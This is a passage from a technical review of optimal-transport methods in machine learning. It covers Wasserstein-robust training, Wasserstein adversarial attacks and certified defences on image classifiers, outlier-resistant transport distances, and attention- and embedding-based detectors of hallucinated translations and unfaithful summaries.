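| Sinha and colleagues' loop, smaller γ | 90.1 | 48.9 | 80.3 | 79.2 |
| Multi-start particle ascent | 91.4 | 54.5 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| Swap-proof network | 91.4 | 57.7 | 82.6 | 82.8 |

Both new methods clearly improve on the older ones under attack, but wasteful moves can't fully explain the improvement. A smoothed transport method in the same comparison wasted about seven times as much as Sinha and colleagues' loop and still reached 50.4% accuracy under attack.

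The CIFAR-10.1 results are less encouraging. Ordinary training beat every robust method by at least 4.5 points, although Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues present the results as evidence of genuine generalisation. Ordinary training also came first on CIFAR-10.2, a second new test set. Training for the worst nearby distribution seems to have made the classifiers worse on these natural shifts.

One possible reason is that the worst distribution may contain images that no camera would produce. *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Li and Jin, 2026) restricts the adversary to distributions that a generative model can produce. Its experiments concern decisions rather than classification. In a navigation task, for example, the method halved collisions. It is an open question whether the same restriction would help image classifiers on natural shifts.

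### Measuring how far brightness moves within an image

The Wasserstein distance can also compare two images directly. Each pixel's brightness is its mass, scaled so that each image's total mass is 1, and the ground cost is the distance between pixels. This gives very different results from comparing the images pixel by pixel.

If the left three pixels in a row of six are white and the right three are black, each white pixel has a mass of 1/3. Shifting the pattern one pixel to the right gives a W1 distance of 1, because all the mass moves one step. Turning the whole row an even grey gives a distance of 1.5, because half the mass moves three steps. But the largest change in any single pixel is 1/3 for the shift and only 1/6 for the grey row, so the shift is the bigger change by the per-pixel measure, even though it keeps the pattern intact. In a row of 32 pixels, again half white and half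 black, the W1 distance is still 1 for the shift but rises to 8 for the grey row.

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) uses the Wasserstein distance to limit how much an attack can change an image. At a radius of 0.1, an attack can move a tenth of the image's brightness by one pixel, or a smaller share farther. Such attacks reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. After adversarial training, a classifier had 76% accuracy under the same attack, but only 80.7% on unaltered images.

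The 76% figure was too optimistic because the attack was weak. To keep the altered images within the radius, it used a version of the Sinkhorn algorithm, whose smoothing overestimates the Wasserstein distance, so the attack stopped well short of the limit. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) corrected this in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*. At a radius of just 0.005, their attack reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy to 3.4%, while the older attack left it at 65.6% even with better settings. At the same radius, a classifier trained with the older attack kept 41.2% accuracy, and one trained with a newer attack kept 56.8%.

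These radii are tiny compared with the image shifts that motivate using the Wasserstein distance. Shifting a whole image by one pixel moves it a distance of 1, which is 200 times the radius at which Wu and colleagues broke the ordinary classifier. So robustness at 0.005 does not guarantee that a classifier will recognise the same picture shifted one pixel to the right.

#### A certificate for moving brightness

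Stronger attacks can overturn results like these, so a proof that no attack can succeed would be more valuable. Wong and colleagues explain why the usual proofs fail here. Many of them compute a range of possible values for each pixel and track these ranges through the network. But even a small budget can move all the brightness of any one pixel to its neighbours. Each pixel's range then covers almost every possible value, and the proof has to allow for all the pixels changing at once.

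Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, solved this by describing changes as flows between neighbouring pixels. If diagonal moves count as one horizontal and one vertical step, W1 is the smallest total flow that turns one image into the other. The method adds random noise to the flows, classifies 10,000 noisy copies of the image and takes the most common label. If that label's share of the votes is p and the noise level is σ, no change smaller than

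ρ = (σ/4) · log( p / (1 − p) )

can alter the result. (In practice p is a cautious estimate that holds with 95% confidence, and the formula already allows for straight-line distances between pixels.)

Flow noise damages an image less than independent noise in every pixel. For example, independent noise gives the total brightness of a 10 × 10 pixel square a variance of 100σ², because all 100 pixels contribute. Flow noise gives it a variance of 40σ², because flows inside the square don't change the total and only 40 flows cross its edges.

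On handwritten digits, the method classified 97.98% of images correctly with a median certified radius of 0.0132, about twice the best median radius achieved with independent noise. On CIFAR-10, the largest median radius was 0.000223, at an accuracy of 77.57%. A radius that small covers moving about 0.02% of the image's brightness by one pixel, so the guarantee has little practical value for photographs.

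The number of noisy copies also limits the certificate. With σ = 0.01, even 10,000 identical votes would certify a radius of only about 0.02. More noise would raise this limit, but it also makes the images harder to classify. At σ = 0.05, accuracy on digits fell to 74%, and the median certified radius was zero.

Levine and Feizi found that their classifiers withstood attacks about a hundred times larger than the certified radius, but they used Wong and colleagues' attack, so the true margin is probably smaller. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) reports that the defence had limited success on time series, both for the certificates and for accuracy under attack.

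### Making the distance itself resist outliers

Because the Wasserstein distance depends on how far mass moves, a few bad samples can easily distort it. Suppose all the reference data lie at 0, and a sample has 99 points at 0 and one faulty measurement at 1,000. W1 between them is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. If all 100 points had moved to 1, a real shift in the whole sample, W1 would be only 1. The difference is even larger for W2, which is 100 for the bad point and 1 for the shift.

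*Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that an outlier's contribution to the Wasserstein distance is its share of the data times how far away it lies, so the contribution has no upper limit. The total variation distance, however, stays at 0.01 wherever the faulty measurement lies.

In 2021, Staerman and colleagues proposed one remedy, which uses the median of means. It splits the sample into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. In the example, five blocks of 20 points have averages of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 50, so the median is 0. To estimate W1, the method replaces the ordinary averages of f in the dual form with medians of means. The faulty measurement then contributes nothing, while the shift of all 100 points still gives a distance of 1. With five blocks, the method can handle two outliers, because at least three blocks remain clean. Using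 more blocks allows for more outliers but makes each average noisier, because it comes from fewer points.

Partial transport leaves some of the mass unmatched. If it can leave out 1% of the sample, it leaves out the point at 1,000 and the distance is 0. Unbalanced transport instead adds a penalty for unmatched mass. With a penalty of 10 per unit, the faulty measurement adds 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, however far away it is. Moves shorter than 10 count as usual, so the shift of the whole sample still counts as 1.

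Recent work has put these ideas on firmer ground. *Wasserstein Filtering* (2026) treats partial, unbalanced and robust transport as closely related, and describes results on how quickly estimates based on them converge as the sample grows. *Robust Simulation Based Inference Through Robust Optimal Transport* (2026) starts from a version that may first replace the sample P with any distribution Q within a small Kullback–Leibler divergence of it:

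min over Q of W(Q, reference), where KL(Q, P) ≤ ε

Deleting the faulty measurement produces a divergence of −log 0.99, or about 0.01, however extreme the measurement is. In *Robust Wasserstein barycenter*, Cheng and Liu (2026) use robust transport to average several distributions, and find the resulting averages less sensitive to outliers on simulated, image and financial data.

"Subspace robust" distances, which Paty and Cuturi introduced in 2019, deal with a different problem, noise spread over many dimensions. They choose the plan T that minimises

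max over E of Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ ‖projection of (xᵢ − yⱼ) onto E‖²

where E is any subspace with k dimensions. The cost therefore counts only the k directions in which the plan moves mass furthest. Suppose a plan has a real shift with a squared size of 4 in one of 100 directions, and noise with a squared size of 0.1 in every direction. The ordinary squared cost is 14, of which 10 is noise. With k = 1, the cost is 4.1, of which only 0.1 is noise. But this does not help with a distant outlier, because the maximum picks out the very direction in which the outlier lies. In the example with the point at 1,000 there is only one direction, so the distance stays at 100.

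A detector has to use partial transport carefully, because the outliers left out may be the anomalies it is meant to find. Ignoring 1% of the training data makes sense if some of them are faulty. But if the detector also ignores 1% of each test batch, it can miss a batch in which 1% of the inputs are anomalies. To avoid this, it would have to report which inputs the plan left out, as well as the transport cost of the rest.

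### Why a robust classifier is not a detector

Making a classifier robust, so that it keeps its label when an input changes slightly, does not ensure that it can detect unfamiliar inputs, which requires giving them different scores from familiar ones. For example, a classifier that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust, but its output contains no information about which images are unfamiliar.

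Sinha and colleagues' training problem also leaves out new classes. The adversary may change an image but must keep its label, and the loss compares the prediction with that label. A photograph of a shoe has no correct label in a digit classifier, so the loss is undefined for it.

Certificates have the same limitation. Suppose the digit classifier labels 99.5% of the noisy copies of the shoe "7". With σ = 0.01, Levine and Feizi's formula gives a certified radius of 0.0132, the same as for a typical digit. The certificate correctly guarantees that a slightly altered shoe will still be labeled "7". A detector could flag images with a small certified radius, but the radius depends only on p, so it would rank images exactly as the share of votes does, and that share is another measure of the classifier's confidence.

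Robust optimisation can still help a detector indirectly, for instance by justifying where Sun and Liu place their artificial outliers.

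## Can the Wasserstein distance detect hallucinated translations?

Computer vision researchers had already used optimal transport for robustness and out-of-distribution detection by 2022, when Guerreiro and colleagues noted that its use for finding anomalies in language was still largely overlooked. They tried it on machine translation, where a hallucination is a translation whose content is detached from the source sentence. For example, one German sentence invites guests to move into their rooms, open the windows and marvel at the view. A model translated it as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." The English is fluent, so a reader who knows no German has no reason to doubt it.

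Unlike in the image problem, the anomaly here is in the output. The German sentence came from the same collection as the training data, so the input was familiar. The detector has to identify translations that the model wrote without properly using the source.

### Turning attention into a distribution

The models in these experiments write a translation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At every step, cross-attention gives each source token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Each layer has several attention heads with their own weights. Guerreiro and colleagues take the last layer, average the weights over its heads, and then average over all m steps:

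π = (1/m) Σₜ aₜ

where aₜ holds the weights at step t. They followed earlier work in using the last layer, although Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, later found a stronger signal in earlier layers.

Suppose the source has four tokens and the translation has two. If the weights are (0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03) at the first step and (0.80, 0.06, 0.07, 0.07) at the second, their average is π = (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05). If the first source token is only a quotation mark, the model has probably not translated the sentence.

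The average discards the order in which source tokens receive attention. π is uniform both for a word-for-word translation that attends to each source token in turn and for a translation that attends equally to every token at every step.

### Three scores

The first score, Wass-to-Unif, compares π with the uniform distribution over the n source tokens. Its ground cost is 0 for mass that stays put and 1 for any move, so it is the total variation distance:

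s(x) = ½ Σⱼ |πⱼ − 1/n|

In the example, the score is ½ × (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.6. The score would be the same if the 85% fell on any other token.

This score depends on the length of the source. If the model spreads its attention evenly over k of the n source tokens, the score is 1 − k/n. When k is 4, the score is 0 for a four-token sentence but 0.8 for a twenty-token one. A long sentence may therefore look suspicious if it has many tokens that the model can safely ignore.

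Wass-to-Data compares π with the attention in good translations instead:

1. Store π for the 250,000 held-out translations with the highest scores from COMET, a metric that compares a translation with a human one.
2. Translate the new sentence and compute its π.
3. Keep the stored distributions whose translations are within 10% of the new translation's length, and pick up to 1,000 of them at random.
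4. Compute W1 between π and each of these, with the distance between token positions as the ground cost.
5. Average the four smallest distances.

The stored translations need not be especially good. Using translations of any quality lowered the AUROC only from 84.2% to 83.3%.

Wass-Combo uses both scores in two stages. If Wass-to-Unif exceeds a threshold τ, the final score is Wass-to-Unif, rescaled to the range of Wass-to-Data. Otherwise, the final score is Wass-to-Data. Guerreiro and colleagues set τ so that only 0.1% of the stored translations exceed it. This threshold did best of the four they compared on the test data, and a stricter one (0.01%) lowered the AUROC from 87.2% to 84.7%. Weighted averages of the two scores did worse than Wass-to-Data alone.

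### What a distance between token positions means

When the ground cost is based on token positions, neighbouring tokens count as similar, even though they often differ in meaning. "Not" and "guilty" can be adjacent, for example, while German often puts two parts of one verb at opposite ends of a clause. Wass-to-Data also compares different sentences, and the third token of one may have nothing in common with the third token of another. The distance therefore measures whether attention falls on similar parts of the two sentences, such as the beginning or the end, but not whether those parts have similar meanings.

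That can still be useful, because token positions have a real order, unlike the classes of an image classifier. Moving the peak of the earlier π one token later gives (0.05, 0.85, 0.05, 0.05), and moving it three tokens later gives (0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.85). The total variation distance from π is 0.8 in both cases, but W1 is 0.8 for the one-token shift and 2.4 for the three-token shift. An extra adverb at the start of a sentence can move the whole attention pattern by one token, and a detector should not treat this as a large change. The data modestly support using positions. When Guerreiro and colleagues replaced the position cost in Wass-to-Data with the 0/1 cost, the AUROC fell from 84.2% to 81.8%.

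Removing the length filter had a larger effect, lowering it to 80.7%. The filter uses the length of the translation, not the source, which helps catch translations that repeat themselves. Suppose a 10-token source produces 30 tokens of repetition. The filter selects normal translations of about 30 tokens, whose sources are probably also about 30 tokens long. If attention is uniform in all of them, the new translation's attention mass is on positions 1 to 10 and the others' is on positions 1 to 30, so W1 is 10. Some of the signal is therefore that the translation is too long for its source. The ratio of the two lengths might catch some of the same errors, but the baselines do not include it.

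### The German–English dataset

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) had built the test data for *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*. They trained a translation model on two thirds of a collection of 5.8 million German–English sentence pairs, and used it to translate about 1.3 million cleaned sentences from the rest. A random sample of these translations would contain very few hallucinations, so they ran ten detection methods and picked suspicious translations from each, generally the 250 with the worst scores and another 250 from the worst 0.4% or so. Professional translators then annotated the 3,415 distinct translations selected.

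| Label | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully detached | 118 | The view from the window becomes friendly staff |
| Strongly detached | 90 | A complaint about ticket prices in Stockholm becomes a description of a hotel there |
| Oscillatory | 86 | "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia" |
| Less severe error | 1,073 | A wrong name or a missing phrase |
| Correct | 2,048 | |

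The selection affects the comparison between detectors. Many of the correct translations are in the dataset because one of the ten methods wrongly flagged them, which counts against that method. But hallucinations that none of the ten flagged are missing, which makes all ten look better. Two of the ten serve as baselines for the Wasserstein scores, so the size of any lead over them is uncertain.

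The hallucinations are also repetitive. The 118 fully detached cases contain only 44 different English outputs. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) took 380 examples with hallucination labels from the dataset and found that the sentence about the friendly staff appeared 104 times, so more than a quarter of these examples are one recurring failure of one model. They also question some of the labels. In one case, the model had reduced a German phrase about something recorded in Brussels in June to "Brussels", which leaves information out but adds none.

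### Results by type of hallucination

Two baselines in the comparison use only the translation model. Sequence log-probability is the average log-probability that the model gave its own output tokens, and the ignored-source score is the share of source tokens that received little attention. Two other baselines use external models. CometKiwi, which was trained on more than a million human ratings, predicts translation quality. LaBSE turns sentences in different languages into embeddings and measures how similar the embeddings are.

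The table gives percentages. "False alarms" is the share of non-hallucinated translations flagged when the threshold catches 90% of all hallucinations. The remaining columns are AUROCs.

| Detector | False alarms | All | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wass-to-Unif | 72.22 | 80.37 | 96.35 | 72.19 | 69.75 |
| Wass-to-Data | 48.15 | 84.20 | 88.24 | 77.60 | 87.80 |
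| Wass-Combo | 47.56 | 87.17 | 96.57 | 78.89 | 85.74 |
| Sequence log-probability | 59.02 | 83.40 | 95.64 | 80.15 | 71.10 |
| Ignored-source score | 72.83 | 79.36 | 95.76 | 77.42 | 59.53 |
| CometKiwi | 53.61 | 86.96 | 87.75 | 81.78 | 93.04 |
| LaBSE | 26.91 | 91.72 | 98.91 | 89.72 | 84.62 |

Wass-Combo is the best detector that needs no external model, but it is far from reliable on these data. When it catches about 265 of the 294 hallucinations, it also flags nearly 1,500 other translations, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct, compared with about 24% for LaBSE. Ordinary translations should cause fewer false alarms, because the dataset consists of suspicious cases. With a threshold that flags 1% of a clean sample of 100,000 translations, Wass-Combo still caught most of the fully detached hallucinations.

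The Wasserstein scores have little advantage on fully detached hallucinations. Wass-to-Unif, which is total variation, does much better than Wass-to-Data but only slightly better than log-probability and the ignored-source score. On strongly detached hallucinations, log-probability beats Wass-Combo. Most of the overall gain comes from oscillatory hallucinations, where Wass-Combo beats log-probability by almost 15 points and even beats LaBSE. LaBSE probably misses some of these because a repeated phrase can still resemble the source in meaning.

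Wass-Combo misses fully detached hallucinations that copy the German sentence, because the model then attends to each source token in turn, as in a normal translation. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that comparing the two texts directly would catch such copies. Wass-Combo also misses mild repetitions, such as "unmistakable in design and design", and sentences that are only slightly detached.

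The scores are quick to compute. On ordinary processors, Wass-to-Unif took less than half a second for the whole dataset and Wass-to-Data took a little over four minutes.

Guerreiro and colleagues also tested translations from Romanian and Nepali into English, 7,000 for each language. These datasets had quality ratings but no hallucination labels, so the researchers counted a translation as a hallucination if at least two of three annotators gave it 1 point out of 100. They found 237 hallucinations from Romanian, almost all fully detached, and 30 from Nepali, almost all oscillatory.

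| Detector (AUROC, %) | Romanian | Nepali |
|---|---|---|
| Wass-to-Unif | 99.30 | 81.49 |
| Wass-to-Data | 96.54 | 90.18 |
| Wass-Combo | 98.75 | 90.16 |
| Sequence log-probability | 91.97 | 26.38 |
| Ignored-source score | 99.16 | 28.66 |
| LaBSE | 99.72 | 92.34 |

The pattern matches the German results. On Romanian, total variation and the ignored-source score both slightly beat Wass-Combo. On Nepali, Wass-to-Data and Wass-Combo score almost the same and lead Wass-to-Unif by nearly 9 points, though this comparison rests on only 30 hallucinations. Log-probability does much worse than guessing on Nepali, which means the model usually gave its repetitive output a higher log-probability than its other translations.

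### Measuring how much the source contributes

Attention weights are limited as a way to detect hallucinations because they show how the model divides its attention among the source tokens, but not how much the source affects the translation. The weights add up to 1 at every step, even if the model makes little use of the source and mostly continues from the words it has already generated.

*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) measured the source's contribution directly, at about the same time as Guerreiro and colleagues developed their scores. It used ALTI+, a method that treats the output of each transformer block as a sum of vectors, one for each input token, and measures how much each vector contributes. Combining these contributions across the layers gives the share of each output token that comes from the source. The detector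 averages this share over the translation and flags translations with a low average.

On fully detached hallucinations in the German–English dataset, this score had an AUROC of 98.7%. When it caught 90% of them, 67% of its flags were correct, compared with 31% for log-probability. Guerreiro and colleagues ran ALTI+ themselves and found that it did slightly better than Wass-Combo on fully detached hallucinations (98.2% against 96.6%), somewhat worse on strongly detached ones (73.8% against 78.9%), and much worse on oscillatory ones (71.4% against 85.7%).

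Dale and colleagues also found that external models did better overall. One of their detectors used a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They multiplied the probability that the translation follows from the source by the probability that the source follows from the translation. The resulting score had an AUROC of 90.9% on all hallucinations, close to LaBSE's 91.7%.

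### A newer model and 18 translation directions

All these results come from small models trained for one language pair. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) reports a broader test with the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. Professional translators annotated between 144 and 197 translations in each of 18 directions, marking hallucinations and omissions, which are parts of the source missing from the translation.

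Their reimplementation of Wass-Combo came within about two points of the original AUROC on the German–English dataset. On the new data, they used a measure that extends AUROC to several levels of severity. Wass-Combo averaged only 53% for hallucinations, which is close to guessing. It averaged about 70% for omissions, perhaps because a model places little attention on the words it skips.

One possible reason for the failure is that most of NLLB-200's attention heads put about 75% of their weight on the end-of-sentence token. For a 20-token source, this alone makes Wass-to-Unif at least 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70, out of a maximum of 0.95, even if the translation is perfect. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* had already reported that translations with most of their attention on this token were largely correct. But removing the token and rescaling the other weights raised Wass-to-Unif's detection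 score only from 49% to 55%, and slightly lowered Wass-Combo's.

NLLB-200's generation settings may also have hurt Wass-Combo. They prevented the model from repeating any sequence of four tokens and capped each translation at three times the source length plus five tokens. These limits prevent many of the severe repetitions that gave Wass-Combo its advantage on the older models.

### OTTAWA: transport between words

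*OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024) also uses optimal transport on the same data, but it transports the words of the translation to the words of the source, without using attention. The ground cost is the cosine distance between the words' LaBSE embeddings, so words with similar meanings are close wherever they appear in the sentence.

Ordinary transport forces every word of the translation to match something in the source, even words the model invented. OTTAWA therefore adds a "null" word to the source, equally distant from every translation word. This distance is normally the median of the distances between source and translation words. Each translation word must send all its mass, while each source word can receive at most its usual share and the null word can receive any amount.

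Suppose a model translates "Hund schläft" ("dog sleeps") as "dog hotel", with these distances:

| | Hund | schläft | null |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| hotel | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

The median of the four distances between real words is 0.75. Ordinary transport matches "dog" with "Hund" and then has to match "hotel" with "schläft". OTTAWA sends "hotel" to the null word instead, so half the translation's mass is matched to no source word. The hallucination score adds this mass to the share of unmatched words. The printed formula counts matched words, which must be a mistake. To detect omissions, the method adds a null word to the translation and transports the source words.

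The table shows averages over the 18 directions, in per cent. BLASER 2.0-QE is an external model trained on human ratings of translations.

| Detector | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Wass-Combo | 53 | 70 |
| Sequence log-probability | 79 | 56 |
| ALTI, contribution of the source | 75 | 48 |
| ALTI, use of each source token | 57 | 77 |
| LaBSE | 78 | 72 |
| BLASER 2.0-QE | 83 | 74 |
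| OTTAWA | 79 | 79 |

OTTAWA is the only detector here that does well on both types of error, and its separate scores usually distinguish hallucinations from omissions. On hallucinations, however, it beats LaBSE's plain sentence similarity by only one point. Ordinary transport with the same word embeddings scores 72% on hallucinations and 79% on omissions, so the null word helps only with hallucinations. OTTAWA also depends on good embeddings. For languages with little training data, such as Kashmiri and Manipuri, its average on hallucinations falls to 67%, compared with 79% for BLASER 2.0-QE.

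Wass-Combo also did poorly from German into English, the direction on which Guerreiro and colleagues had tested it, so rare languages do not explain its failure. In Huang and colleagues' results for that direction, it reached only 65% on hallucinations, while log-probability reached 90% and OTTAWA 96%.

### Translations by large language models

Large language models now do much translation work, and most have no separate cross-attention. The source and the translation form one sequence, so the attention weights on the source tokens no longer add up to 1, and Wass-Combo would need changes to work. Recent work on such translations uses other detectors. For instance, *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) uses BLASER 2.0-QE to find hallucinated translations for training.

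The errors have changed too. Vasileva and Sim, who work for a commercial translation provider, found that language models often add fluent, plausible content to an otherwise correct translation. In one example, the Dutch translation of "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" specifies that the programme is North Korea's. An addition this small barely changes a sentence-level similarity score such as LaBSE's.

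Guerreiro and colleagues' work partly inspired their detector, which could not use attention because their evaluation system has no access to the translation model's weights. The detector instead runs a word aligner and flags two or more consecutive words in the translation that match nothing in the source. In a test on 197 English–Italian translations, it found 17 of 22 small additions but also raised 59 false alarms. Some came from imperfect alignment, as when the Italian for "get" needed three words. In three cases, the translation correctly spelled out something that the English left implicit.

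## Does the translation signal carry over to summaries?

Summarisation models also generate text from a source, and many have the same kind of cross-attention as the translation models that Guerreiro and colleagues studied. If hallucinated translations leave traces in the attention weights, unfaithful summaries, which make claims that the source does not support, might too. Onyshchuk and colleagues tested this in June 2026. They first re-examined 3,414 of the German–English translations, using all six layers of the model instead of only the last, and then applied the same kind of score to news summaries.

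### A second look at the translations

The original Wass-to-Unif, from Guerreiro and colleagues, averages the attention over the whole translation and then takes the total variation distance to the uniform distribution. Onyshchuk and colleagues instead measure W1 to the uniform distribution at every step, with the distance between token positions as the ground cost, and then average these distances.

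The change matters more than it seems to. Suppose the source has four tokens, and at each step all the attention falls on one of them:

| Where the attention falls | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Each token in turn | 0 | 1.25 |
| The first token at every step | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| The second token at every step | 0.75 | 1 |

The first row is an ordinary word-for-word translation. The original score separates it clearly from the two rows in which the model is stuck, while the new score puts it between them. The new score can still work if a stuck model usually attends to one end of the sentence, such as the final full stop or the end-of-sentence token, but it will tend to miss a model that is stuck in the middle.

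The next table gives AUROC in per cent. Layer 2, the third of the six layers (numbering starts at 0), was best for fully detached hallucinations.

| Type of hallucination | New score, best layer | New score, last layer | Original score, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully detached | 94.6 | 75.0 | 96.4 |
| Strongly detached | 67.2 | 46.1 | 72.2 |
| Oscillatory | 66.7 | 37.4 | 69.8 |

Onyshchuk and colleagues conclude that the signal lies in layers 1 to 4, and that the last layer is misleading for the subtler types because its attention is always concentrated. But the original score got better results from that same last layer than the new one gets from any layer. The likely culprit is the order of averaging. If the last layer attends sharply to one source token after another, every step looks concentrated, even in a good translation. Wass-to-Data, which still averages the attention first,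 held up in the last layer, at about 72% on strongly detached hallucinations and 79% on oscillatory ones. (The comparison is approximate, because the new study counts 324 hallucinations where the original counted 294.)

Two other measures describe how attention moves. Step-to-step transport is the W1 distance between the attention at one step and at the next, so it is zero if attention stays the same. It averaged 0.082 for hallucinations and 0.124 for correct translations. These values suggest that positions run from 0 to 1 along the sentence. If so, attention moves by an average of about an eighth of the sentence per step in correct translations and a twelfth in hallucinations.

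Routing consistency looks only at the source token with the most attention at each step. If token j wins on a share pⱼ of the steps, then for each layer

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

and the score is the negative of H, averaged over the layers. It is 0 when the same token wins every time. Correct translations averaged −1.77 in layer 2, as if about six tokens had taken equal turns, while fully detached hallucinations stayed near 0 in every layer. The AUROC for these was 95.7%, the highest in the study, but it fell to 67.2% for strongly detached hallucinations and 50.8% for oscillatory ones.

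The study's best detector of full detachment uses no optimal transport. Its score also depends partly on the translation's length. A two-token translation can have at most two winners, so its score cannot fall below −0.69, and it will look suspiciously consistent even if it is good.

The timing of attention also differs. In correct translations, attention moves quickly over the source for roughly the first quarter of the output and then settles. In hallucinated translations, it is concentrated from the first step. A detector might therefore catch a hallucination before the model has finished writing it, though Onyshchuk and colleagues did not measure how well an early score would do. They report that the averages for hallucinated and correct translations differ significantly on every measure, but their significance tests assume the translations are independent. Many of the hallucinations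 repeat the one sentence about friendly hotel staff, so the evidence is weaker than the same number of independent translations would provide.

### The test on summaries

The summaries came from AggreFact, a benchmark introduced in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) that combines nine sets of human judgements. Onyshchuk and colleagues used 558 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which mostly reuse the article's wording, and 558 from XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries that rephrase much more freely.

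They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful summaries that the detector accepts and the share of unfaithful ones that it flags. This corrects for the imbalance in the CNN/DailyMail set, where 89.8% of the summaries are faithful. A detector that accepted every summary would have an accuracy of 89.8% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

The main comparison is with *MiniCheck* (2024), a model with 770 million parameters that predicts whether a document supports a claim. It was trained on 14,000 synthetic examples made with GPT-4 and 21,000 examples from an existing dataset. *FIZZ* (2024) reports results for other detectors on the same two parts of AggreFact, including AlignScore (a smaller model of the same kind) and ChatGPT prompted with a simple yes-or-no question. The table shows balanced accuracy in per cent.

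| Detector | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Transport on attention, T5-base | 57.2 | 57.6 |
| Transport on attention, Flan-T5-large | 55.6 | 61.4 |
| ChatGPT | 56.3 | 62.7 |
| AlignScore | 62.5 | 69.6 |
| MiniCheck | 69.9 | 74.3 |

The attention scores are close to the early ChatGPT results but far behind those of models trained to compare texts. Onyshchuk and colleagues also fitted a classifier to their transport measures on the CNN/DailyMail summaries and applied it to XSum. Its balanced accuracy was 44.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the pattern it had learned on CNN/DailyMail tended to give the wrong answer on XSum.

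### Ignoring the source and misusing it

Onyshchuk and colleagues explain the weak results by distinguishing two failures. In retrieval failure, the model ignores its source, which shows in the attention weights. In content misuse, the model attends to the right words but gets their meaning wrong, so the attention can look normal.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) uses a news article that illustrates the difference. The article reports that Zac Goldsmith has won his party's nomination for mayor of London and will probably face Sadiq Khan. One model correctly wrote that Goldsmith had been chosen to contest the election. Another called Khan a "former London mayor". The article mentions both Khan and the office but does not support that claim. A hypothetical third model that wrote about friendly hotel staff would be an extreme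 case of ignoring the source.

Reduce the article to four tokens and suppose that the average attention is as follows (the weights are invented):

| Summary | Goldsmith | Khan | mayor | full stop | Total variation from uniform | W1 from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsmith chosen to stand | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Khan as former mayor | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
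| Friendly hotel staff | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Both scores single out the hotel summary, but no threshold on either would separate the false statement about Khan from the true one about Goldsmith.

This is a limit of such scores, but it may not be why they failed on AggreFact. Onyshchuk and colleagues argue that most errors in summaries are "extrinsic", meaning that the model attends correctly and then goes beyond the evidence. Maynez and colleagues, whom they cite for the term, define it almost the opposite way. An intrinsic error misrepresents material from the source, as with Khan, while an extrinsic error adds material that the source doesn't contain, as when one model turned Zac Goldsmith into "Nigel". Maynez and colleagues suggest that a model prone to extrinsic errors behaves more like one writing without a source.

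According to Tang, Goyal and colleagues, about 70% of the errors in XSum summaries and half of those in CNN/DailyMail summaries are extrinsic. By the original definition, then, a large share of the errors should be ones that attention might reveal.

A simpler explanation is dilution. A hallucinated translation is often wrong from beginning to end, but an unfaithful summary may contain only one wrong name. Suppose a summary has 20 tokens, and the score is 0.4 at 19 steps and 0.6 at the step where the model invents a name. The average is 0.41, too close to 0.4 to distinguish from ordinary variation. The study did not break down its results by type of error, so we cannot tell from them whether dilution or misuse is the cause.

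### Whose attention was it?

A more basic problem is the source of the attention weights. Guerreiro and colleagues took them from the models that had produced the translations. Onyshchuk and colleagues took them from T5-base and Flan-T5-large, but the AggreFact summaries came from versions of BART, PEGASUS and T5 that other researchers had trained to summarise news. T5-base and Flan-T5-large must therefore have processed finished summaries, most or all of which some other model had written.

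The attention weights therefore show how T5-base relates the two texts, and are at most indirect evidence of whether BART used the article. If BART ignored the article and invented a name, for example, T5-base may still search the article for that name when it processes the summary. The experiment tests whether one model's attention can be used to check another model's summary. This is useful to know, but it is not the question raised by the translation results, and a poor score cannot show that BART attended to the right words and misused them.

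In a smaller experiment on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, Onyshchuk and colleagues compared T5-base's attention with the quality of its own summaries. At any of the 12 layers, they found no difference in how concentrated the attention was between summaries that shared many words with the human-written ones and those that shared few. But word overlap is a poor guide to faithfulness. Maynez and colleagues found that it tracked human judgements of faithfulness less well than a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another.

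### How far above chance?

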